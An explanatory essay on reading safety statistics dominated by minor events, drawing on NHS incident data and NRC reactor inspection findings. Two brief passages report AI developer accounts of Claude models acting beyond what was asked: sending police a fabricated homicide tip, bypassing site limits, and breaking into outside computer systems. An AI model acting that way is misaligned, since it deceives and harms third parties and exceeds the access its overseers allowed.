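# How to read safety statistics in which most events are minor

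## What the share of minor events measures

Organisations that run or supervise dangerous activities keep records of what goes wrong. Hospitals log falls and medication errors, nuclear regulators log faults their inspectors find, and AI developers have begun to publish accounts of things their models did without being asked. These organisations usually sort the events by seriousness, and most events rank near the bottom. The public summary is therefore often a single percentage showing that nearly all the events were minor.

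A typical example, "98% of findings were of very low significance", comes from American nuclear power. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013), an audit for the US Congress, covers about 12,000 inspection findings at reactors from 2000 through 2012, of which about 2% ranked above the lowest grade. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) reports a similar share, with about 97% of more than 4,000 findings in the lowest grade and 12 in the highest grades.

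The 98% figure means that officials put 98 of every 100 findings recorded by inspectors in the lowest grade. It doesn't show how many findings there were, how many reactors ran for how many years while they accumulated, or how serious the other 2% were. Anyone who concludes from the percentage alone that the plants are safe is guessing at those facts.

### The basic terms

The *minor share* is the number of events graded minor divided by all events counted. A hospital that records 200 incidents and grades 188 of them minor has a minor share of 94%.

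The grades come from a *severity scale*, an ordered set of categories. NHS England, which oversees the public health service in England, uses five: no harm, low harm, moderate harm, severe harm and fatal. Its *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* classes harm as low if the patient needed only extra observation or minor treatment, and as severe if the patient was permanently injured or needed more than two additional weeks in hospital.

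The share of minor events can also depend heavily on which grades are counted as minor. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* tabulates 739,846 incidents graded for physical harm. Staff graded 64% of them as no harm. Including low harm raises the share to 94.2%, the figure NHS England gives in its text, and including moderate harm as well raises it to 99%.

A *reporting threshold* is the rule for what gets recorded. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, would normally make no finding against a plant that missed one hourly update to a state agency during an event without safety consequences. The NRC calls such below-threshold issues "minor", so the 98% consists of findings one step above what the NRC calls minor. NHS England sets its threshold much lower and counts anything unexpected that harmed a patient, or could have, as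 an incident.

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which events could occur, such as flights, working hours, miles or conversations. For most hospitals, NHS England measures it in bed days, each of which is one bed occupied for one day. In early 2026, acute hospital trusts recorded from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. This fourteenfold range doesn't reliably show how much danger differs between trusts, because NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and a high rate may reflect a more open culture.

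A *base rate* is how often something occurs in comparable cases, used as a starting expectation. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January, February, March 2025)* reported that 93.7% of English incidents involved low or no harm, and its *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* reported 94.1%. Anyone who knew those two figures could have guessed the following quarter's 94.2% without knowing anything about what happened in that quarter.

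The last two terms are *actual severity*, the harm an event caused, and *potential severity*, the harm it could credibly have caused had circumstances differed slightly. Suppose a nurse picks out a medicine that has been stored at the wrong temperature, and a colleague notices before the patient receives it. The actual severity is nil, but the patient might have come to serious harm if the colleague had been on a break. NHS England tells staff to grade the actual harm and not to speculate about potential harm. The NRC's colour grades instead mostly reflect how much a fault raised the risk of core damage or a radiation release, so a finding can rank high even if nobody was hurt. In English hospital statistics, "minor" therefore means that an event caused little harm, while in American nuclear statistics it means that a fault added little risk.

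AI developers face the same choice. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described a group of cases in which its Claude models had taken unwanted actions on real websites. It graded the cases by actual severity, judging that they had "minimal real-world impact". In one case a model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the tip was marked as spam and never reached the department's crime centre, but the police said that this limited impact did not make the fabrication less serious. The company and the police could therefore grade the event differently even if they agreed on the facts.

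### Three quantities that readers confuse

People rarely care about the minor share for its own sake. They want to know how often something terrible happens, or how much damage is being done overall, and they take the share as a stand-in. Written out, the three quantities have little in common:

- The minor share is $m/N$, where $m$ is the number of minor events and $N$ the number of all events counted.
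- The rate of severe events is $s/E$, where $s$ is the number of severe events and $E$ the exposure.
- Total harm is $H = \sum_g n_g h_g$: for each grade $g$, multiply the number of events $n_g$ by the harm per event $h_g$, then add up the results.

If events are graded only as minor or severe, and the minor share is $p$, then the number of severe events is $(1-p)N$ and their rate is $(1-p)N/E$. The minor share does not determine $N/E$, the number of events recorded per unit of activity, which depends on the reporting threshold and on how diligently people report as well as on how much goes wrong. Total harm is $N[p\,h_{minor} + (1-p)\,h_{severe}]$, so calculating it also requires the number of recorded events and the harm done by an event of each kind, neither of which can be derived from $p$.

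Two hypothetical plants each log one million working hours. Plant A records 1,000 events, of which 990 are minor. Plant B records 100, of which 95 are minor. In this example, a severe event does 1,000 times the harm of a minor one.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Events recorded | 1,000 | 100 |
| Minor events | 990 | 95 |
| Severe events | 10 | 5 |
| Minor share | 99% | 95% |
| Severe events per million hours | 10 | 5 |
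| Total harm (one minor event = 1) | 10,990 | 5,095 |
| Part of the harm from severe events | 91% | 98% |

Plant A has the higher share of minor events, but also twice as many severe events and slightly more than twice the harm. It could truthfully report that 99% of its events were minor, even though the other 1% caused about 91% of the harm.

The factor of 1,000 is an assumption, and the 91% depends on it. With a factor of 100, severe events would account for about half of A's harm. The ranking of the plants survives any factor, though, because A has more events of both kinds. (Choosing such severity weights sensibly is a problem of its own.)

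The share can also move in the wrong direction. If plant A prevented half of its minor events and none of its severe ones, fewer people would get hurt, but its minor share would drop from 99% to 98%. Plant B could reach 99% without preventing anything, by logging another 400 trivial events it previously ignored. A third plant with the same hours and 100 events, 99 of them minor, would have the same share as A but a tenth of its severe events.

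Real records contain milder versions of this. In the figures that GAO compiled for the NRC's regional offices, 98.6% of findings in the West were low-grade, compared with 96.7% in the Southeast, yet the West had slightly more higher-grade findings per reactor (2.2 against 1.9). In the English hospital data, the share of minor events rose by only half a percentage point between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while the number of severe and fatal incidents fell 12%, from 8,784 to 7,737. A reader of the headline percentage would have missed that fall, though some of it may come from records that staff have yet to update.

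The share of minor events shows which of two sites has the lower rate of severe events only if both sites record the same number of events per unit of exposure and grade them the same way. The site with the higher minor share then has the lower severe rate. These conditions seldom hold, as the spread from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days suggests.

### Why the share is nearly always high

A broad reporting system will produce a high share of minor events almost regardless of how safe the activity is. One reason is that it accepts reports of near misses and harmless slips, which far outnumber serious events. Those who run such systems usually want these reports, and NHS England keeps most recording voluntary to encourage more of it. The other reason is that dangerous activities have layers of protection. A pharmacist checks the prescription, a backup pump starts when the first one fails,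 and an error caught this way is recorded as an event without harm. A severe event usually requires several protections to fail together.

In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.88 million reports from English acute hospitals between 2003 and 2013. Staff had graded 70.3% of the incidents as harmless and 0.9% as causing severe harm or death. In early 2026, with a new reporting system and a wider range of care providers, the severe and fatal grades together made up a similar share, 1.05%. Howell and colleagues found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality, and concluded that reporting rates should not be used to assess hospital safety.

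The mix of grades also depended on who was reporting. The odds that a report described a harmless incident were about three times as high when it came from a pharmacy, and clinicians' odds of reporting a death were about three times those of other staff. If a hospital persuades its pharmacists to report more, its share of minor events will probably rise even if nothing changes for patients.

Narrowing the record lowers the minor share. A register that includes only deaths has a minor share of zero, however safe the industry is. In March 2026 the NRC voted to change how it assesses findings. According to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, it expects the change to reduce the number of findings of very low significance that it documents. If that happens and other things stay equal, the minor share at American reactors will fall, and someone who reads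 it as a safety score will think the plants have become less safe.

Widening the search can bring the share of serious cases close to zero. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by its models into outside computer systems and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Dividing four by 481 million gives a tiny fraction, but that fraction doesn't indicate how much damage the break-ins did.

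### What the share is good for

The share of minor events is a reasonable statistic for planning work. Organisations use severity grades to decide which cases to look at first and how closely, and they can use the minor share and the total count to work out how many cases will need close review. Under the reporting system that England used until recently, clinicians individually reviewed every report of severe harm or death (NHS England, 2021). At the volumes of early 2026, the same rule would require about 86 reviews a day, out of more than 8,000 graded incidents. A manager can use that figure to decide how many reviewers to hire, and would need twice as many if the share of severe cases doubled while the total stayed the same.

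The share of minor events can also help show whether inspectors are spending their time well. For the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff reviewed ten years of findings under the procedure for checking how plants identify and fix their own problems. That procedure produced 972 findings, more than any other, and 12 ranked above the lowest grade. None of the 12 came from the large team inspection held every two years, so the staff proposed folding that inspection into smaller yearly checks. The proposal is open to argument, since inspections may also deter problems that they never find. But a breakdown by grade is directly relevant to the staff's question of where inspection hours turn up serious faults.

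Neither use requires anyone to believe that a high share means a safe plant or a safe hospital. For that, a reader needs more information, and can ask for it in roughly this order:

1. What counted as an event, and who decided how serious each one was?
2. What share do comparable systems report, and is this one unusual?
3. How much of the total harm sits in the few events above the lowest grades?
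4. Was there enough exposure for the worst kind of event to show up at all?
5. Do the minor events have the same causes as the severe ones, so that fewer of the former would mean fewer of the latter?
6. If the figure counts AI incidents, where did the reports come from, and how many incidents would never have reached the people counting?
7. If an AI developer is describing its own models, how many conversations or tasks did it search, and how likely was the search to catch a serious case?
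8. Which numbers did the publisher leave out, and would they change the picture?
9. After all that, what does the high share still support?

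## Checking what was counted and who graded it

A reactor fault counts towards the 98% only after several people have decided that it belongs in the record. The NRC inspects reactors under the Reactor Oversight Process, which it started in 2000 after criticism that its earlier system was inconsistent and highly subjective. It grades findings green, white, yellow or red, and the 98% are essentially the green ones. How much a reader can learn from them depends on what inspectors leave out before they assign a colour, and on how much of the sorting relies on judgement.

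### From an inspector's concern to a colour

At least two NRC inspectors work at each plant, and specialists visit from regional offices, but they can examine only a sample of the equipment and routines. For example, the fire protection procedure long called for 16 to 24 samples, which the inspectors chose.

The NRC calls anything an inspector notices that could affect safety or security an issue of concern. Inspectors pursue it further as a possible finding only if it is a performance deficiency, meaning that the company failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter on grading, leaves out hazardous equipment conditions that don't stem from such a deficiency, though other NRC programmes may take them up. The 98% is therefore a share of the companies' lapses and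 excludes hazards that nobody could have foreseen, however serious.

This definition also affects how many findings one problem produces. If a pump breaks because the plant had no adequate maintenance procedure, the deficiency is the lack of that procedure, and the broken pump is its result. The NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) allows inspectors to record a single deficiency when several faults have the same immediate cause. NRC officials told GAO that regional offices have some latitude to combine issues into one finding or split them into several. If an office has 49 green findings and one white one, 98% of its findings are minor. If it splits every green finding in two, that share rises to 99%.

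The next step is a screen called "more than minor", which a deficiency must pass to become a finding. The company still has to fix a deficiency that doesn't pass, but inspectors normally leave it out of their public reports, and it never gets a colour. Until May 2026, inspectors applied the screen by working through general questions and comparing the deficiency with a list of examples. Regional branch chiefs, who supervise small groups of inspectors, largely made the decision.

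A deficiency that passes becomes a finding and gets a colour. A first round of questions identifies the clear green cases. For many of the others, analysts estimate how much the deficiency added to the reactor's core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the fuel core. The thresholds below come from the 2026 manual chapter, and the descriptions in the third column are those GAO reproduced in 2013.

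| Colour | Added core damage frequency, per year | Safety significance, 2013 wording | Safety significance, 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in 1,000,000 | very low | very low |
| White | above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | low to moderate | low |
| Yellow | above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | substantial | moderate |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | high | high |

A second set of thresholds, each ten times lower, applies to the risk of a large early release of radiation. Some lapses don't fit either calculation. For lapses in emergency planning, expert panels set the thresholds instead.

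The descriptions of the two middle grades have become milder. A reader who compares a "substantial" finding from 2013 with a "moderate" one from 2026 may think the second was less serious, though both were graded yellow.

A finding's colour depends on the plant as well as the fault. GAO describes two findings about auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply cooling water when the main supply fails. Faulty components had disabled the pumps in both cases, but one finding was green and the other white. NRC officials explained that the result varies with the plant's design, its backup equipment and how long the pump was unavailable. Two graders can therefore correctly give similar faults different colours.

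Far more people check the higher grades than the green ones. Regional offices settle green findings themselves. Anything that looks white or worse goes to a review panel that includes headquarters staff. The NRC allows 255 days from identifying the problem to issuing a final grade. The 2% of findings graded white or worse are therefore more reliable than the 98% graded green, and the boundary between "green" and "not recorded" is the least supervised in the system.

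The grades do separate very different findings. GAO counted more than 4,000 findings from 2001 through 2005. A typical green one concerned a worker who didn't wear the proper radiation detector, while one of the 12 in the highest grades concerned a steam generator tube that failed and raised the risk of a radiation release.

### Regional differences in green findings

Similar reactors did not collect similar numbers of green findings, which suggests the screen didn't work the same way everywhere. The evidence is a GAO comparison of the NRC's four regions from 2000 through 2012, whose lowest class combines green findings with the mildest violations on a separate enforcement scale.

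| Region | Lowest-class findings per reactor | Higher findings per reactor | Lowest-class findings per 1,000 inspection hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 96.8 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Southeast | 57.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Midwest | 131.2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| West | 153.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

The West recorded 2.7 times as many low-grade findings per reactor as the Southeast, but only slightly more high-grade ones. The Midwest's higher figure in the third column comes from one category of violations on the enforcement scale.

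NRC officials offered several innocent explanations for the gap, and GAO checked those for which it could get data. More inspection time didn't explain it, because the West had the fewest inspection hours of any region. Its inspectors recorded 2.3 times as many low-grade findings per 1,000 hours as those in the Southeast. (GAO reports a ratio of more than 3.5 because it also divides each region's rate by its number of reactors. Findings per hour already account for a region's size, so 2.3 is the fairer figure.) Reactor age didn't explain the gap, because older reactors might have more small faults and the West's were the youngest on average. Extra scrutiny of poorly performing plants didn't explain it either.

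The one remaining explanation was that companies that own several plants can share resources and lessons between them. In the Southeast, 94% of reactors belonged to such companies, compared with 24% in the West. GAO thought this might explain part of the difference but couldn't tell how much. It also had no data on the quality of maintenance.

The remaining possible explanation is differences in judgement. Some NRC officials, including inspectors in the West, told GAO that their region pursued low-grade findings more aggressively and that branch chiefs interpreted "more than minor" differently. An internal NRC review had come to a similar view in 2006. GAO did not establish that judgement caused the gap, but it criticised the NRC for never analysing the causes, which meant the NRC couldn't know whether its offices were applying the rules consistently.

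Later events make it more likely that inspectors' judgement produced the gap between regions. According to the NRC, the gap peaked in 2013. In 2015 the agency trained inspectors in applying the screen, and green findings then declined and the regions moved closer together. The training can't be credited with the whole change, since the NRC also changed other rules between 2015 and 2019 and revised its list of examples in 2019. But if plant conditions alone had produced the gap, training inspectors should have done little to close it.

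Differences this large can change the headline figure. If the West's inspectors had recorded low-grade findings at the Southeast's rate per reactor, they would have logged about 1,200 instead of 3,225. With the same 46 higher-grade findings, the region's minor share would have been 96.3% instead of 98.6%.

A reader who suspects that a count depends on who recorded it can look for events that are hard to overlook. The NRC separates "self-revealing" findings, in which a fault affects the plant's equipment or operation, from those that an inspector has to look for. A pool of oil next to a diesel generator is a self-revealing fault. Over about 20 years, self-revealing green findings fell by 25% to 50%, depending on which years are compared. Green findings identified by inspectors fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose more sharply through 2024. The pandemic, which disrupted inspections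 in 2020, explains part of that swing. The self-revealing count is steadier and is probably the better guide to the condition of the plants.

### Faults that nobody graded

Comparing regions can reveal uneven grading, but not a fault that inspectors everywhere would have missed. Such a fault surprised American reactor operators and their regulator, the NRC, in March 2002, nearly two years after the Reactor Oversight Process began. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, extensive corrosion had left a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel head, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. According to GAO, the discovery led the NRC to re-examine how its oversight could have missed such corrosion.

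A missed fault has no grade, so it can't lower the minor share. If a plant has 20 green findings and one dangerous fault that nobody has noticed, its minor share is 100%. When somebody finds the fault and the NRC grades it red, the share falls to 95.2%, even though the plant was in more danger while the fault was unnoticed.

Performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, have a similar limit. Companies submit these figures to the NRC every quarter, and inspectors verify them. From 2001 through 2005, 156 readings, fewer than 1% of the total, fell outside the NRC's acceptable category. An indicator can only detect the kind of trouble it measures, so a count of shutdowns won't reveal corrosion at a reactor that keeps running.

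In 2006, four years after Davis-Besse, GAO still thought the process could be better at catching early signs of decline. The NRC responded by paying more attention to safety culture, the habits that ensure a plant takes its problems seriously, largely through the findings. Inspectors note whether a finding has an underlying cause, such as poor decision-making or a failure to correct known problems. By 2013, four findings with the same cause within a year could lead the NRC to open a broader issue against the plant. It had done so at 46 of 65 plants between 2001 and 2012.

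Nearly all findings are green, so this warning system relies mostly on them. Each may add little to the risk of an accident, but several with the same cause can show that a plant has stopped fixing its problems.

### The 2026 change in the screen

In February 2026, NRC staff proposed a stricter screen, under which inspectors would generally document a green finding only if the lapse had an actual impact. For faults that could start an accident, this means an effect on the plant's stability, such as an unplanned shutdown. For safety equipment, it means that the equipment was inoperable or unavailable. A lapse that only reduced a safety margin, with the equipment still working, would normally count as minor. Under earlier NRC guidance, an issue could be more than minor even if the equipment was still operable.

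The NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* explains why the staff chose this middle course over keeping the old screen or abolishing green findings altogether. The old questions used phrases that the manual never defined, such as "potential to lead to a more significant safety concern". Inspectors with similar training could read those phrases differently, while they have less room to disagree about a shutdown or a failed pump.

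The other reason was that green covered too much. A calculation error that left equipment working perfectly could produce a green finding, and so could an error that disabled the same equipment. The staff thought the public couldn't tell these cases apart, and that each green finding would mean more if there were fewer of them. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the 98% figure. Anyone who took that figure to represent small but real equipment problems was also counting paperwork errors.

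The NRC's staff had little confidence in green counts as a measure of safety. To argue that reactors had become safer since 2000, the agency relied mainly on other evidence. Accident precursors, which are events that contain part of the sequence leading to a severe accident, had fallen by about 60%. Unplanned shutdowns had roughly halved. The average number of findings above green per year was about 70% lower after 2015 than before, although changed security thresholds explain some of that drop. Green findings had also declined, but the staff gave that decline less weight because the counts depended on how inspectors interpreted the screen.

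The argument against the change is that a problem can exist well before it has any impact. If a company quickly repairs a failing part without asking why it failed, there may be no impact to document, but the cause remains. The staff acknowledged that a rigid rule could hide repeated failures and gradual losses of safety margin, and that fewer green findings would make safety culture harder to track. They expected to have to revise the thresholds for spotting shared causes.

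*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) explains that low grades can come from valuable work, since engineering inspections look for equipment that is close to failing, before it fails, and so mostly yield findings of very low significance. Marzano, an NRC commissioner, voted for the new screen but warned that the combined changes could make a proactive process reactive. His colleague Crowell also voted in favour. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* points out that an unknown fraction of deficiencies would now appear only in the companies' own records, and cites a dissenting staff view that this would leave a gap in which problems could grow.

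Several safeguards partly address this concern. Objections from within the staff led to a broader rule that covers all inoperable equipment. With approval from headquarters, inspectors can still document an issue that is new, keeps coming back or seriously erodes a safety margin. Reports will also list noteworthy repairs that resulted from an inspection, so that later inspectors can follow up on them. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* adds that the NRC will still tell companies about minor issues it doesn't document and expect the companies to correct them promptly.

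The memorandum *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the Commission approved the new screen on 25 March 2026. The screen took effect on 18 May, the date on the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026). Crowell objected to the staff's plan to drop the team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems. He argued that judging the inspection by its lack of higher findings misrepresented its purpose, which is to check whether a company's own system for catching problems works. The Commission kept a smaller version of the inspection, to be held every three years.

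The Commission moved the other way on engineering, cutting the annual inspection to once every three years. The staff had listed that annual inspection first among the features that would keep oversight strong despite the new screen, so the cut weakens their reassurance.

The effect on the minor share is simple arithmetic. Take a hypothetical year in which inspectors record 400 green findings and 8 higher ones:

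| | Green findings | Higher findings | Minor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 400 | 8 | 98.0% |
| New screen halves the green findings | 200 | 8 | 96.2% |
| The NRC abolishes green findings | 0 | 8 | 0% |

Neither the plants nor the number of higher findings changes in any of these rows. The NRC confirms that it changed only the boundary between minor and green, not how it evaluates potentially higher findings. How far the green count will actually fall is unknown. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver expects fewer green findings but does not expect them to disappear.

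Any chart of the share that runs through 2026 therefore needs a visible break in May. The number of higher findings per reactor is easier to compare across that break, but the reform may affect it too. The same package cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, and Benney (2026) gives 1 July as the starting date for the revised procedures. Inspectors with less time may also find fewer serious faults. If findings of every colour decline in 2027, the reform could explain at least part of the decline.

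Inspectors can drop an issue without deciding whether it was a deficiency if the rules are ambiguous, settling the question would take a lot of work, and the issue is probably of very low significance. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the NRC has expanded this option, which takes more potential green findings out of the record.

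The other change affects the ratings of whole plants. The NRC places each reactor in one of five performance categories based on its findings and indicators. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the best category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. In January 2026, the Commission decided to stop counting white findings towards the category if companies identify them themselves, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). The motive is sensible, since companies have more reason to look for problems if reporting one doesn't hurt their rating. But the change also means more reactors can be in the best category without any of them becoming safer.

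### Testing the grades

A reader who knows the grading rules still cannot tell how graders apply them unless somebody has checked a sample of their work.

The easiest check is blind regrading, in which a second grader grades each event from its description without seeing the original grade. The sample should include plenty of events that the first grader called minor, because even a low error rate among them can leave many serious events misclassified.

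Suppose an agency has graded 10,000 events, 9,800 of them as minor. A panel regrades 300 of the minor events, chosen at random, and raises the grade of three. If the other minor events contain errors at the same rate, about 98 in total deserve a higher grade. The minor share would drop only from 98% to 97%, but the number of more serious events would rise from 200 to 298. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number of events graded too low could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 280. The agency would have to regrade a larger sample before publishing a corrected total.

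Agencies often report how frequently two graders agree, and this figure is misleading if nearly everything is minor. Two people who each call 2% of events serious, choosing them at random, will agree on about 96% of all events. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

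If two graders each mark 20 of 1,000 events as serious, but only 10 of these are the same events, they agree on 980 of the 1,000, or 98%. Chance alone would produce 96.08% agreement, so kappa is (98 − 96.08) / (100 − 96.08), or about 0.49. Each grader rated as minor half of the events that the other rated as serious, and a publisher should report that figure along with kappa. The same test works for software that grades events, including the language models that sort some collections of AI incidents.

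Graders with the same training can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. At least some of the regraders should come from outside the organisation.

The NRC has tried milder versions of these checks. From 2009, its regions exchanged inspectors, sent branch chiefs to visit other regions and had a joint team review a cross-section of inspection reports. Officials told GAO that the sample was too small to support conclusions about the whole agency. Under the new rules, if staff want to depart from the result of the screen, a review board must consider the case and a senior official must approve the change. A published count of such cases would give outsiders some idea of how often criteria meant to be objective still lead to disagreement.

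The most useful sample for checking the 2026 screen is one drawn from issues below its threshold. Crowell asked for a review of how companies handle issues that now count as minor, along with the findings that inspectors still document. The Commission ordered a broader assessment of the combined effects of its reforms. That assessment will miss the issues that the new screen removed from public view unless it examines the companies' own records.

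Regrading is limited because the regrader sees only what the first inspection team wrote down. If the team overlooked a fault or described it too mildly, the regrader will probably make the same mistake. The remedy is to have a second team inspect the same site soon after the first, before conditions change, and without knowing what the first team found.

State agencies carry out the regular inspections of American nursing homes, and federal inspectors separately inspect a small sample of the same homes. If the federal team finds serious harm that the state team missed or graded as minor, that is evidence that the state's figures understate severity. The state's own tally of minor deficiencies can't provide that evidence, even if it looks complete.

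Two inspections also allow a rough estimate of the detection probability, the chance that an event is noticed and recorded at its true grade. Suppose the first team records 40 serious faults at a group of sites and the second records 30, with 24 faults on both lists. The first team caught 24 of the second team's 30, so its detection probability was about 80%. Its 40 faults were therefore about 80% of the total, which was probably about 50. The two teams together listed 46 different faults, so they probably both missed about four.

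The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every fault was equally easy to find. Some faults are harder to find than others, so both teams will tend to miss the same ones, such as corrosion in a spot inspectors seldom examine. The true total is therefore more likely to be above 50 than below.

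## Comparing the share with a base rate

In 2025, NRC inspectors recorded 64 security findings at American nuclear power plants and at two fuel factories that handle highly enriched uranium. They put 62 of the 64, or 96.9%, in the lowest classes. The figures come from the NRC's annual *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Even a reader who trusts all 64 classifications can't tell whether 96.9% is good, bad or ordinary without knowing what share to expect.

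### Finding the share to expect

The first comparison to make is with the same system's earlier years, because the sites, inspectors and rules are mostly the same. The table uses the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2021 and the editions for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2015 row comes from *NRC’s 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings*, by Tabirian. "Low" combines green findings with the mildest violations on the NRC's separate enforcement scale, and "higher" means everything above those.

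| Year | Inspections | Findings | Low | Higher | Minor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 242 | 138 | 136 | 2 | 98.6% |
| 2021 | 176 | 66 | 64 | 2 | 97.0% |
| 2022 | 193 | 140 | 133 | 7 | 95.0% |
| 2023 | 184 | 168 | 166 | 2 | 98.8% |
| 2024 | 180 | 123 | 121 | 2 | 98.4% |
| 2025 | 162 | 64 | 62 | 2 | 96.9% |

From 2021 through 2024, 484 of 497 findings were low, or 97.4%. The 2025 figure is therefore about what a reader would have expected from those four years.

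In five of the six years, inspectors made exactly two higher findings, so the minor share in those years changed only because the number of low findings did. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of higher findings stayed the same while the total number of findings fell by 48%, which lowered the minor share from 98.4% to 96.9%. Security could appear to have declined slightly or improved a lot, depending on whether a reader looks at the share or the total.

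Inspectors made 10% fewer visits in 2025, partly because a lapse in government funding paused routine inspections for six weeks. At 2024's rate of findings per inspection, the 162 inspections in 2025 would have produced about 111 findings, so fewer inspections explain only about 12 of the 59-finding drop. The NRC attributes much of the drop to fewer findings in cybersecurity, access control and equipment testing, and also to its own change of approach. In June 2025 it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items that each procedure requires, so some of the drop is probably due to faults that nobody looked for.

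Earlier years are a worse guide once inspectors start looking at different things. In 2022 the NRC made cybersecurity part of its routine inspections, and total findings rose from 66 to 140. By 2023, cybersecurity accounted for 94 of the 165 findings at power plants. A reader might therefore start the comparison in 2022, but the share for 2022 through 2024 is also 97.4%.

A system without a usable history has to be compared with systems that have a similar reporting threshold. The NRC's safety findings are a reasonable match for its security findings because both had to pass a "more than minor" screen, and about 98% of the safety findings from 2000 through 2012 were low-grade. The English hospital figure of 94.2% is a poor match. Hospitals have a much lower reporting threshold and grade harm instead of added risk, so the gap of about three percentage points doesn't show that reactors are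 better protected than patients.

The comparison group also has to be large enough. The two fuel factories had 28 violations from 2021 through 2025, and 26 of them (92.9%) were in the lowest class. Two fewer serious violations would have made the share 100%.

### Shares that safe and unsafe operators both report

An ordinary share of minor events can still be reassuring if unsafe operators rarely achieve it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how reassuring it should be.

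Take 1,000 hypothetical operators, of which 100 are unsafe. Suppose 90% of the safe operators and 80% of the unsafe ones report that at least 97% of their events were minor. That makes 810 safe operators and 80 unsafe ones. A reader who sees such a share knows that the operator is one of these 890, and 80 of 890 is 9%. In symbols:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{high share}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.89} \approx 0.09$$

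Seeing the 97% figure lowers the reader's estimated chance that the operator is unsafe from 10% to 9%. The change is small because an unsafe operator is almost as likely to produce such a figure (80%) as a safe one (90%).

Five high shares in a row would bring the chance down to about 5.8% if each year were independent evidence. The years usually aren't independent, because an operator that grades leniently or overlooks serious faults tends to do so every year. The fifth high share therefore adds less evidence than the first.

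A test that unsafe operators often fail is much more useful. Suppose 2% of safe operators and 30% of unsafe ones fail a realistic drill. One failure raises the chance that an operator is unsafe from 10% to about 63%. A pass lowers it only to about 7%, since most unsafe operators pass too.

These percentages are all invented, and in practice readers have to estimate the real ones. One way is to compare the shares that operators reported in the years before a serious accident with the shares reported by similar operators that had no such accident. If the shares are about the same in both groups, the share is no use as a warning.

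Even without such data, a reader can work out the most that a very common good rating could show. According to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), 85 of 94 reactors got the NRC's top rating for 2024 and 90 of 95 for 2025. Suppose that ten of the 95 were unsafe and that all five reactors below the top rating were among them. With only five reactors below the top, the rating could not identify more of the unsafe ones. Five of the 90 top-rated reactors, or 5.6%, would still be unsafe, compared with 10.5% of all 95.

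The actual ratings probably don't sort reactors that well. Two of the five lower-rated reactors, both at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, missed the top category because their operator had failed to maintain the public address system. Hope Creek in New Jersey missed it for what sounds like a more worrying reason, water in the lubricating oil of an emergency generator.

### How much 64 findings can show

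The 62 low findings are a complete count, so the 96.9% has no sampling error as a description of 2025. But most readers want to know how often this system produces higher findings in general, and 2025 is a small sample for estimating that.

An exact binomial interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the sample. It treats each finding as having the same unknown chance $p$ of being a higher one, independently of the others. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which two or more higher findings among 64 would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper end is the value at which two or fewer would be that improbable:

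$$(1-p)^{64} + 64\,p\,(1-p)^{63} + 2016\,p^2(1-p)^{62} = 0.025$$

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two higher findings, and 2,016 is the number of ways to pick two findings out of 64. Solving the equation gives an upper limit of 10.8%, and the corresponding equation for the lower limit gives 0.4%. The observed rate of higher findings was 3.1%, but the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere between these limits. We should therefore expect between 89.2% and 99.6% of such a system's findings to be minor.

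That range is too wide to rank 2025 against any other year in the table. Pooling the findings from 2021 through 2025 gives 15 higher findings among 561, with an interval of 1.5% to 4.4%. This narrower range assumes that the rate stayed the same for all five years.

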